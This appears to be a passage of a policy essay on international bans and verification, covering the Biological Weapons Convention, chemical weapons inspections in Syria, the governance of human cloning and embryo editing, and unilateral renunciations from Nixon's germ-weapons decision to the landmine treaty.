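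Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, gave the reasons in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). Mahley thought supporters were wrong to model the protocol on the chemical weapons treaty. The ingredients for chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable plants, whereas almost any sizeable biological laboratory could switch to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant sites, and the list kept changing. Inspectors would see a random sample of an almost random list, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. Their visits could also reveal trade secrets and details of American defences against germ weapons.

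Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, answered each of these points. The draft asked countries to declare only their most relevant sites, which surveys put at 30 to 50 in Canada, 40 in Italy and 50 in the five Nordic countries together. The United States had itself pushed to shorten the list, so it was odd to reject the draft because the list was incomplete. Mahley had said in 1994 that the new measures should be mandatory and legally binding. They argued mainly that Washington had compared the protocol with a perfect system, when the alternative was the existing treaty, which had no required declarations and no visits.

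Mahley was probably right about the random visits. Pearson and colleagues assumed 2,500 declared sites worldwide, with inspectors visiting 90 of them (3.6 percent) a year. At that rate, a declared site would have about a 31 percent chance of a random visit in ten years, and a secret site would have none. Such visits would have done little to deter the people who ran Biopreparat.

The investigations would have been more useful. A team that reached Sverdlovsk within weeks of the outbreak could have drawn the map that Meselson's team drew in the 1990s. If Moscow had refused to let the team in, the refusal would have counted against the Soviet claim that tainted meat caused the outbreak. James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, took a similar view of the whole draft, telling Congress that finishing it would improve American security despite its clear imperfections, according to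 the introduction to Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001).

The other countries could have adopted the protocol without the United States, but they did not. Their inspectors would have had no access to one of the world's largest biotechnology industries, and the countries that worried them most might have stayed out too. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the members had to suspend that year's review conference.

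### Another round of talks

Verification returned to the agenda in December 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block its report. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty, which would include an AI system to verify compliance.

By February 2026 the members had agreed that the next review conference, in 2027, should create a further group on compliance and verification, but they disagreed about what it should cover. Under the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* (2025), the new group would report to the following review conference, due in 2032, or to an earlier special conference. Four years of talks about inspection have therefore mainly produced an agreement to hold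 more talks, and inspectors are unlikely to start work before the 2030s.

The group has made more progress on two smaller bodies, one to review new science and the other to help poorer members with peaceful biology. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft by the end of August. The rest included some long-running disputes. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists export controls among the most contested issues, since some members want easier access to biological materials and others want to keep the right to refuse sales.

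CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had objected in recent sessions, though in August the United States also questioned the words "legally-binding". Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding". The last session, a five-day meeting, opened on 7 December. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the session that AI could dramatically increase the threat from biological weapons.

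### Has the ban restrained anyone?

American officials thought that about four countries had biological weapons programmes in 1972 and about ten in 1989. According to the Arms Control Association, Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, testified in June 2001 that 13 were seeking the capability. In recent reports, the State Department accuses two members, Russia and North Korea, of having offensive programmes and raises concerns about China and Iran.

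If these counts are right, the number of suspected programmes roughly tripled while the treaty was gaining members, then fell. But the counts are rough. "Seeking a capability" is a looser test than having a programme. Iraq was a prime suspect in 2001, but after the 2003 invasion American searchers found no sign that its programme had survived the mid-1990s. Some of the fall also had little to do with the treaty. Inspectors and sanctions ended Iraq's programme, and South Africa closed its own as apartheid was ending.

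There is better evidence that the treaty changed what governments are willing to admit. No government today claims to have biological weapons, while India, Pakistan and North Korea announced their nuclear tests. Secrecy makes a weapon less useful, because enemies can't fear an arsenal they don't know about and armies can't easily train to use a secret weapon. It also gives rivals less reason to build their own. The United States did not restart its programme even after Pasechnik and Alibek revealed the Soviet one. CBW Events credits the treaty with a major part in keeping these weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared.

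The rival explanation is that few generals wanted biological weapons. Sunlight kills many germs, those that survive take days to make soldiers ill, and a change of wind can carry them back to the attacker. A country with nuclear weapons has a more reliable way to threaten its enemies. That would also explain why the United States could ignore the Soviet programme. Iraq used chemical weapons repeatedly in the 1980s but never fired its anthrax warheads, although in 1991 it may have held back for fear of nuclear retaliation.

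The weapons were not useless, however. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that aircraft could spread germs over very large areas, and the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people to work on the weapons, so it presumably thought they had some value. The treaty probably did most to restrain countries with only a mild interest in them, because the shame of being caught outweighed a doubtful military gain. A ban without inspectors would probably work less well for a technology that many governments badly wanted.

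### What inspectors changed in Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members and an organisation of about 500 people, the OPCW, to check on them. Its inspectors watched members destroy every stockpile they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The United States finished last, in July 2023. Checks on ordinary industry are much less extensive. Pearson and colleagues report that for 2000 the inspectors planned only six visits to some 5,500 general chemical plants. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none ever has.

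Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of this declared stock left the country by June 2014. But Syria had kept some chemicals back, and a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 killed more than 80 people. Government forces also dropped chlorine, which Syria could legally own because industry uses it.

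Inspectors collected samples and witness statements, and UN and OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian government for the sarin. Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. In 2021 the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights. Inspections had led to the removal of most of the arsenal and established who used the rest, but governments could not agree on a serious punishment. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors back in, and the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have links to the old programme.

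## Why has no one openly cloned a person when no treaty forbids it?

The Soviet Union built germ weapons in breach of a treaty it had ratified. By contrast, no worldwide treaty forbids human cloning and many countries have no law against it, yet as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person.

To clone an animal, a scientist replaces an egg's nucleus, the part of a cell that holds nearly all its DNA, with the nucleus of a body cell, such as a skin cell. A chemical or electrical signal then makes the egg divide as if a sperm had fertilised it. Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in July 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell.

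In research cloning, often called therapeutic cloning, scientists grow a cloned human embryo and take stem cells from it after about five days, which destroys the embryo. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would instead transfer the embryo to a woman's womb so she could give birth. Governments broadly agree on rejecting reproductive cloning, but they have never agreed about research cloning.

### Bans in some countries, no rules in others

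The International Federation of Fertility Societies (IFFS, 2016) asked respondents in 66 countries about their cloning rules and lists answers for 63 countries and territories. Reproductive cloning was not allowed in 55 of them, its status was unknown in seven, and Uruguay allowed it with restrictions. No respondent knew of anyone attempting reproductive cloning.

These answers overstate how much law exists, because twelve of the 55 respondents said that their country had no regulations on cloning. Some respondents were wrong, including one of the twelve, who was from Switzerland, where the constitution bans cloning. The older *Human Cloning Policies* found formal bans in about 46 countries, less than a quarter of the world's total. It comes from the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns for limits on human genetic engineering.

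The United States has no federal ban. Congress considered several bills after Dolly but enacted none, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. By 2015, 17 states had banned reproductive cloning, and seven of those had also banned research cloning, according to The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning*. In the other states, the main obstacle is the FDA, which said in 1998 that anyone who wanted to clone a person would need its permission.

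*Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) surveyed 30 countries and found none that permitted reproductive cloning. Each either prohibited it or had no rule, and a country without a rule would probably write one quickly if anyone tried to clone a person. The United Kingdom acted quickly in 2001, when its law appeared to have a gap. *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning* recounts that the Pro-Life Alliance, which opposed cloning, argued in court that the country's 1990 embryo law didn't cover cloned embryos. The High Court agreed that November, and Parliament banned reproductive cloning less than three weeks later. Higher courts then overturned the ruling.

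The main binding treaty on cloning is a protocol that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, adopted in 1998. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) reports that 23 of the council's 47 members had ratified it. A country can't ratify the protocol without ratifying the council's wider convention on biomedicine. Germany stayed out because it considered the convention too weak in protecting embryos, and the United Kingdom stayed out because it considered the convention too strict on research. Both countries still ban reproductive cloning at home.

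### How the UN treaty failed

In August 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to negotiate a treaty against reproductive cloning alone. Hardly any government defended the practice. But the United States, Costa Rica and many mainly Catholic countries wanted to ban research cloning as well, because they thought that banning only reproductive cloning would implicitly endorse it. Countries that allowed research cloning, including the United Kingdom, would not sign a treaty that banned it. Lorenzi's *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN* reports that, before a UN meeting on the subject, 63 science academies called for a ban on reproductive cloning that left research cloning legal.

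In November 2003 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 80 to 79 to postpone discussion of a treaty on human cloning. The Assembly later gave up on a treaty and adopted a non-binding declaration on 8 March 2005, with 84 countries in favour, 34 against and 37 abstaining. In it, the Assembly asked governments to ban every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government can read this as a call to ban all cloning, or only the kinds it considers incompatible with human dignity.

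The treaty failed because of a dispute over research cloning, not because of free-riding, since no government was hoping to clone babies while the others held back. Opponents of research cloning could block the popular ban on cloning babies to gain leverage for an unpopular ban on research cloning. They lost little by the delay, because nobody was cloning babies anyway. The same dispute stopped legislation in the United States, where the House of Representatives passed a ban on both kinds of cloning in 2001 and 2003 but the Senate never did.

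UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, revived the effort to agree a treaty in 2008. Its committee of independent experts set up a working group, which recommended one that year, withdrew the idea in 2009 and returned to it in 2010. Some developing countries without their own cloning laws wanted a treaty. But Germany, which had co-sponsored the original proposal, now backed the status quo, and the United States asked why the idea was "back on the table". Langlois, who attended several meetings, points out that the experts insisted on consensus, which gave each of them a veto. The experts called for a treaty again in 2015 and government representatives welcomed their recommendations, but by 2017 nobody had begun to draft one. A 2026 review, *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*, still describes an international consensus against reproductive cloning and a non-binding declaration.

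### False claims and real monkeys

In 2002 the Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori said that a patient was eight weeks pregnant with a clone, but he never produced any evidence. That December Clonaid, a company linked to the Raelians, a religious movement that believes aliens created life on Earth, announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve. It never allowed an independent DNA test. In January 2004 Panayiotis Zavos, an American fertility specialist, claimed that he had transferred a cloned embryo to a woman, who did not become pregnant.

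These claims affected the law more than the science. According to *Legal and Ethical Approaches to Stem Cell and Cloning Research* (Isasi, Knoppers and colleagues, 2004), the projects of Antinori and the Raelians helped push governments to act. *Human gene editing* lists the Raelian hoax among the events behind Canada's 2004 law on assisted reproduction, which banned cloning.

Human embryos proved hard to clone. In 2004 and 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk published fraudulent claims to have made stem cells from cloned human embryos. A team in Oregon led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov succeeded in 2013. In January 2018 scientists in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by the method used to make Dolly the sheep. Using cells from a fetus, they transferred 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy babies. Using cells from an adult monkey, they transferred 181 embryos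 to 42 surrogates and got 22 pregnancies and two births, but both babies died soon afterwards. No one has confirmed the birth of a cloned human.

Most clones fail because a body cell's DNA carries chemical marks that keep many of its genes switched off. The egg has to clear these marks within hours so that the embryo can develop from the beginning, but it often leaves some in place. The resulting faults may appear only later in pregnancy or after birth.

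### What has held people back?

Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor, found the lack of attempts hard to explain. Greely (2020) points out in *'A real mystery'* that scientists had known for nearly seven years that human embryos could be cloned, and that many countries had never banned putting a cloned embryo in a womb. Laws therefore can't be the whole explanation. The prospect of a ban may still deter people in countries without one, because a pregnancy takes nine months and the British Parliament needed less than three weeks to pass its ban.

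Professional sanctions may be another reason. Scientists who tried to clone a person would risk their grants, their posts and perhaps their medical licences, and the main societies for stem cell research and reproductive medicine both reject the practice, according to *Lessons Learned from Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* (2020). But Antinori and Zavos sought publicity for their plans despite almost universal condemnation. If their claims were even partly sincere, laboratory failures probably stopped them.

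The danger is a stronger explanation. At the success rate the Shanghai team had with adult cells, a doctor would need more than 40 women to carry embryos to get two babies, and both babies would die. If danger is the main reason, attempts should appear as the method improves. None appeared after the improvements of 2013 and 2018, but the method still fails far too often for a clinic to sell it, so the prediction remains untested.

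There may also be few customers. A person who can't produce eggs or sperm can usually have a child using a donor's, and few people seem to want a copy of themselves or someone else. Yet pet owners pay about $50,000 for a cloned dog, which suggests that some people would pay for a copy of someone who had died if the method worked and the law allowed it. Most people also find human cloning repugnant. In Gallup's polls since 2001, roughly four in five Americans or more have called it morally wrong.

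The record shows that neither laws nor professional sanctions are enough on their own to explain why nobody has cloned a person. It can't separate the effects of danger, disapproval and weak demand, because any of the three would result in no births, and danger and disapproval also reduce demand. A technology with similar rules and more demand provides a better test.

### Edited embryos

CRISPR, a tool developed in 2012, lets scientists change a gene by cutting DNA at a chosen place. If they use it on an embryo that grows into a baby, the change is heritable, meaning the baby can pass it on to future generations.

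Heritable editing had at least as many laws against it as cloning did. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. Of these, 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. Two of the four researchers work for the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against the practice. Many of the rules predate CRISPR. The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024) notes that most European Union countries have ratified the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine, which bans heritable changes.

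Countries are as divided over laboratory research on editing embryos as they are over cloning. The Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* reports that, of 96 countries, 11 explicitly permit scientists to edit embryos that will never be placed in a womb, 23 prohibit it, and 56 have no policy.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, because the girls' father had the virus. *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology* notes that Chinese guidelines already prohibited this. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine for practising medicine illegally. By then a second woman had given birth to a third edited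 child.

He Jiankui faced the same legal and professional barriers that a human cloner would, so those barriers can't have been decisive. His task was much easier than cloning, because clinics had been making embryos by IVF for 40 years and editing one took only an extra injection. Eight couples signed up, one withdrew, and the other seven produced two pregnancies. Probably few of the couples were looking for a gene-edited child, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment and He offered it to them free.

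Scientists condemned He's work, but less completely than they had condemned cloning. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (2025), the organisers of the international summit where He spoke called clinical trials too risky but said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them. Prominent scientists then called in *Nature* for a moratorium. The public was more favourable, with 72 percent of Americans in a 2018 Pew Research Center poll saying it was appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease.

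The consensus held at first. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for deaf couples, and Russia's health ministry replied that permission would be premature. In 2021 China made implanting an edited or cloned human embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. The World Health Organization published a framework for governing human gene editing that year and proposed to review it within three years. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* (2026) reports that no review had appeared by the end of 2025 and calls the rules fragmented and largely voluntary.

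### Looking for a willing host

By 2025 embryo editing also had investors. Preventive, a San Francisco company, incorporated that year with money from the family office of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and from Brian Armstrong, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. According to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which the newspaper's Katherine Long described in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*, executives had privately said that a couple with a genetic disease was interested, and the company was considering work in the United Arab Emirates. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, denied that it had found a couple and said it would not try to produce a baby until research had shown the method to be safe.

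Greely told KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* that no federal statute bans editing embryos, but that a doctor needs the FDA's permission to put an edited embryo in a woman. Congress bars the FDA from considering such requests, so a company can do its laboratory work in most American states but has to go elsewhere for a pregnancy. The presenter of the KQED programme was therefore only roughly right to call the practice illegal in the United States. Another startup, Origin Genomics, was testing its gene-repair technology on cells in New York in September 2026, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026).

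It is unclear how willing the Emirates would be. Long said embryo editing is legal there, while Baylis and colleagues listed the country among the five whose bans allow exceptions. A company with enough money could ask for an exception, and the government could grant one without breaking a treaty, since it has joined none on the subject, including the Council of Europe's convention.

Other governments would have few ways to respond. The FDA was able to write to the New York clinic that sent an embryo to Mexico because the clinic's laboratory was in New York, but it would have much less power over a company that did everything in Abu Dhabi. The parents could fly home with the baby, and no country is likely to turn a baby away at the border. The risk also falls mainly on the child and its descendants, so foreign governments have less reason to quarrel with the host country than they would over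 a dangerous germ.

Demand for editing may be small. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, told KQED that couples who risk passing on a disease can already use IVF and choose a healthy embryo. If each parent carries one faulty copy of a gene, each embryo has a one in four chance of inheriting the disease. With four embryos, the chance that all are affected is (1/4)^4, or about 0.4 percent. Only a few couples, such as two people with the same recessive disease, can't have an unaffected child this way.

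The market for improving healthy children would be much larger. Harrington says Preventive works only on disease, but according to Long, Armstrong has talked privately about fertility clinics that combine several technologies to improve human development, for example by increasing bone density. Harrington has suggested that editing could one day cost $2,000 to $5,000 per cycle. At that price, a single host country could serve many foreign customers.

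## Can one country's renunciation start a global rule?

A company that wants to edit embryos needs only one country that allows it. Opponents of a technology sometimes hope that one government can persuade others to give it up by doing so first.

One country's renunciation could lead to a global rule in several ways. Its government may show that doing without the technology costs less than others feared. It can ask others to stop without looking like a hypocrite. Its companies, shut out of a business that foreigners can continue, may lobby for a treaty that binds their rivals. Diplomats can also use its law as a starting text.

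Simple treaty models give this hope limited support. When harm is additive, outsiders in these models make the same choice whatever others do, so one country's example would change nothing. With weakest-link harm, an example can matter if few countries are going ahead with the technology. In the earlier example, going ahead earned a country 15 but risked a disaster for everyone. If three countries have gone ahead, each adds 12.8 to its own expected losses by continuing, so none wants to stop alone. If one stops anyway, it loses a net 2.2, but each of the other two then adds 16 to its own expected losses by continuing and would do better to stop. If all ten had gone ahead, eight would have to stop before the last two wanted to.

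### Nixon gives up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He extended the decision to toxins in February 1970, and the army destroyed the stocks between 1971 and 1973.

The United States gave up little by renouncing germ weapons, because it had nuclear weapons. The speechwriter William Safire recalled Nixon's reasoning that the country would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The biologist Matthew Meselson had argued to the White House that cheap weapons of mass destruction would mostly help weaker countries. Nixon also kept the chemical stockpile, although chemical weapons had attracted the most criticism. An army nerve gas test had apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968, and American forces were using tear gas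 and herbicides in Vietnam.

Nixon's renunciation helped along a treaty that Britain had already drafted. Britain had abandoned its own offensive programme in the 1950s, and in July 1969 it submitted a draft ban on biological weapons alone to the disarmament talks in Geneva. The Soviet Union wanted the same treaty to ban chemical weapons too. Nixon endorsed the principles of the British draft, and in March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand. The superpowers submitted identical drafts that August, and the treaty opened for signature in April 1972, less than two and a half years after Nixon's announcement. France refused to sign but banned biological weapons in its own law that June.

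Negotiators reached agreement partly by weakening the text. The British draft would have let the UN secretary-general investigate alleged use of biological weapons, but the final treaty sent complaints to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Contrary to Nixon's hopes, the Soviet Union, the other leading biological power, then secretly expanded its programme. That programme dated from the 1920s, but Nixon's renunciation may have made cheating more tempting. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. If so, the United States undermined its own example. The renunciation helped produce a treaty and probably made it easier for countries with little interest in biological weapons to reject them, but it did not restrain the Soviet Union.

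### Spray cans

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer and called for a ban on their use in spray cans. Sweden was the first country to impose one, in January 1978, and Canada, Norway and Denmark quickly followed, according to Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018). The United States announced its ban in March.

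The American ban took effect in stages, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for most aerosols in October 1978 and stop making the spray cans in December. They could ship existing stocks between states until April 1979. The ban covered CFCs only as propellants, the gases that push the product out. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) notes that manufacturers could still use them in aerosols as solvents and active ingredients.

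Aerosols had accounted for about half of American CFC use, but the ban was cheap because propane and butane could replace CFCs in most cans, and many people had already switched to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants.

Not every country copied it. The European Community limited aerosol use in 1980 and capped its capacity to make CFCs well above what its factories were producing. When treaty talks began in 1982, each side promoted the rule it already had. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed a worldwide aerosol ban, which would have cost them almost nothing. The Europeans proposed a worldwide cap on capacity, which would have let their production grow. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that this dispute helped delay an agreement. The talks produced only a general convention in 1985, with no limits on the chemicals.

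The talks progressed after the United States proposed going beyond its own law and phasing out nearly all uses of CFCs. American companies came to support international limits partly because they feared being regulated alone. When the EPA suggested limits on non-aerosol uses in 1980, producers objected that foreign rivals would gain. The agency dropped the idea, but environmentalists sued to revive it, and in September 1986 the industry's lobby group endorsed international limits. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol a year later, nine and a half years after the American aerosol ban.

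The 1978 aerosol bans had shown that a country could give up a major use of CFCs cheaply, and they made American demands harder to dismiss as hypocrisy. But American companies wanted a treaty to bind their foreign rivals mainly because they expected another American law. They had already absorbed the cost of the 1978 bans. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 and renewed growth in CFC sales also put pressure on governments, so a treaty might have come even without the aerosol bans.

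### Carter and plutonium

Reprocessing chemically extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Power companies can recycle the plutonium as new fuel, but governments can make bombs from it, as India did in 1974. In October 1976 President Gerald Ford decided that reprocessing should not proceed until the world could control that risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing*. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter went further and deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely, arguing that the United States could have an economic nuclear industry without it.

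PBS describes the policy as an attempt to turn other nations away from the technology by example. France, the United Kingdom and Japan continued to pursue it. Japan's refusal was expected. Mink (1977), in *State Department Views on the Partial Response to PD-8*, had described its firm position two days before Carter's announcement. Britain's Parliament approved a large new plant in 1978, and France expanded its plant at La Hague.

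These countries had more to lose than the United States, which had plenty of coal and uranium. They expected uranium to become scarce and planned to run a new generation of reactors on plutonium. Carter also gave them little reason to think a general rule was coming. Papers Past's *America moves to limit nuclear fuel*, a 1977 newspaper report, reports that Carter said the United States had no desire to stop France and Germany from running their plutonium extraction plants and would only urge them not to sell such plants to other countries. The halt also covered only commercial plants, so the United States could go on extracting plutonium for its bombs.

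American pressure influenced other countries more than the American example did. PBS notes that this pressure affected particular decisions by various governments, and in 1978 France withdrew from a contract to build a reprocessing plant in Pakistan. However, a two-year international study that Carter had sought ended without condemning reprocessing.

In *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)*, Spurgeon Keeny argued that history had shown Carter's halt on reprocessing to be wise. He has a good case on the economics. President Reagan lifted the halt in 1981, but American companies did not return to reprocessing because fresh uranium was cheap. Britain closed its last plant in 2022, after customers had left and its separated plutonium had reached about 140 tonnes, enough for about 17,500 bombs at the IAEA's figure of eight kilograms each. Carter was apparently right that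 countries could do without reprocessing, but Britain took 45 years to reach the same conclusion.

### The anti-satellite pledge

A missile fired from the ground or an aircraft can smash a satellite into thousands of fragments that endanger other spacecraft for years. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) reports that 16 destructive tests of anti-satellite weapons since 1968 left more than 6,300 pieces of debris. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed satellites with missiles. In November 2021 a Russian test created more than 1,800 trackable pieces, and the seven people aboard the International Space Station had to shelter in their capsules.

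In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles and asked other countries to do the same. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea that December by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. By January 2025, 37 countries had followed the United States, according to *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, a paper from Secure World Foundation, an American group that studies space policy. The foundation thinks global norms grow in this way, through national commitments, UN votes and repeated discussion.

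But none of the 37 followers had ever run such a test. SpaceNews (2023) reported that Russia and China voted against the resolution and India abstained. Of the four countries that have run such a test, only the United States has therefore made the pledge. The number of followers is also no longer growing quickly. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*, published in October 2026, still puts it at about three dozen. It also notes that in most of the countries that made the pledge, including the United States, any later government can drop it.

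The United States gave up little by making the pledge. It had not destroyed a satellite since 2008, and the Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that the wording still allows tests against simulated targets. The pledge also doesn't prevent the United States from using the missiles in a war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that the tests are of little use to any country. Satellites travel on predictable paths, so they are easier to hit than incoming warheads, and a country can use missile defence tests to show that its interceptors work. The debris also threatens the tester's own satellites.

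Russia and China have not joined the pledge to give up the tests. They object that it leaves out the weapons that worry them most, above all American interceptors based in orbit. In 2004 Russia made a rival promise not to be the first to put weapons in space. By October 2025, 37 countries had made the same promise, according to Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023, since updated). The Soviet Union had already placed more than a dozen weapons in space between 1963 and 1982, and there is evidence that Russia may have tested more since 2017. The Lowy Institute's article concludes that each side offers binding rules only where it gives up little that it values. In Geneva in July 2026, the American delegate preferred voluntary rules and listed seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space, none of which mentioned the missile pledge.

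Competition has since moved to weapons the pledge doesn't cover. In September 2026 the United States acknowledged for the first time that it had weapons in orbit, according to Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). China tested an orbital weapon in October. It is unclear what the weapon was, according to Trevithick and Altman's *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (2026), and anonymous sources told Reuters that the test left no dangerous debris. The American pledge covers missiles launched from below, not weapons already in orbit, so neither step would break it. Biologists similarly avoided the American gene-splicing rules by building the insulin gene from chemicals.

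In 1985 Congress barred American tests of anti-satellite weapons against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union did not conduct such tests either. The next year President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban.

### Landmines

Anti-personnel landmines explode when someone steps on them or comes close, often decades after a war has ended. In 1992 the US Congress suspended exports of the mines for a year, and several European countries then stopped their own exports. In March 1995 Belgium became the first country to ban the mines by law. Few of the countries that acted early expected to need the mines.

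Talks on a worldwide ban on landmines failed in 1996 because they worked by consensus and several large military powers objected. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited any willing government to sign a complete ban in Ottawa before the end of 1997. Austria had prepared a draft, and 122 countries signed the treaty in December 1997, less than three years after Belgium's law. The United States had asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and stayed out when the others refused.

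Canada got a strict text quickly by leaving out the countries that would have weakened the text. China, Russia and the United States have never joined the treaty, but Russia's western neighbours gradually did, starting with Lithuania in 2003 and ending with Poland, which joined after Finland ratified in 2012 (Delval and Rogers, *Legality and Reality*, 2026).

Those neighbours left after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, describes them as part of the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland's withdrawal took effect in January 2026, according to European Interest's *Finland withdraws from Ottawa Convention to enhance its defence capabilities*, and Poland's followed. Human Rights Watch objected in *Five European States Withdraw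 from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) that the exits put civilians at unnecessary risk.

The treaty's exit rule gave these countries a reason to leave early. Withdrawal takes six months, and a country that is at war when that period ends stays bound until the war is over. This rule applies to Ukraine, which also announced plans in 2025 to withdraw, while its neighbours left in peacetime.

Norway and Belarus border Russia but have stayed in the treaty. According to Ivanova (2026), Belarus, Russia's ally, had destroyed all 3.4 million of its mines by April 2017 and has never signalled any intention to withdraw. About 160 countries remain in the treaty, and members have destroyed more than 50 million mines. The ban also influenced the United States, which stopped exporting the mines and hardly used them after 1991, until it sent some to Ukraine in late 2024. But the treaty held least well among members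 that faced a large, hostile outsider and so had the most to lose by giving up mines.

### What the successes had in common

| Renunciation | Cost to those who went first | Talks that could take it up | Leverage over others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germ weapons, 1969 | Low | British draft already in Geneva | Moderate, since a treaty needed the United States | Treaty in under 2.5 years, but the Soviet Union cheated |
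| CFC spray cans, 1978 | Low | Began in 1982 | Strong, through a large market | Treaty in 9.5 years, eventually universal |
| Plutonium reprocessing, 1977 | Low | A study, but no treaty draft | Strong over buyers of plants, weak over France and Britain | Main producers continued |
| Anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | Low | UN talks, already divided | Weak over Russia and China | 37 followers, three of the four testers absent |
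| Landmines, 1992–95 | Low for most | Blocked, so Canada started new ones | Weak over large military powers | 122 signatures in under three years, later five exits |

A renunciation may spread only if the first country gives up little, but that can't explain why some spread and others didn't, because the first country gave up fairly little in all five cases. The two that spread, on CFCs and germ weapons, also had negotiations that turned the renunciation into a treaty, though the CFC talks began four years later. In both, the United States was important enough that other countries could not easily reach an agreement without it. How much the other countries had to give up probably mattered at least as much. They could replace CFCs, and most had no germ weapons. France and Japan thought they needed plutonium, and Finland decided it needed mines.

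Five cases are too few to separate these explanations. They form ten possible pairs, so a trait that exactly two cases share has a one in ten chance of matching the two successes by luck. Someone who checked seven unrelated traits of this kind would have about a 52 percent chance of finding at least one match.

The well-known examples are also a biased sample, because people forget renunciations that nobody copied. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. Governments are also more likely to give something up when they already expect a general ban. Britain proposed its treaty four months before Nixon's announcement, so some of the credit that Nixon's example usually gets may belong to a negotiation already under way.

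## Which countries could build frontier AI if others stopped?

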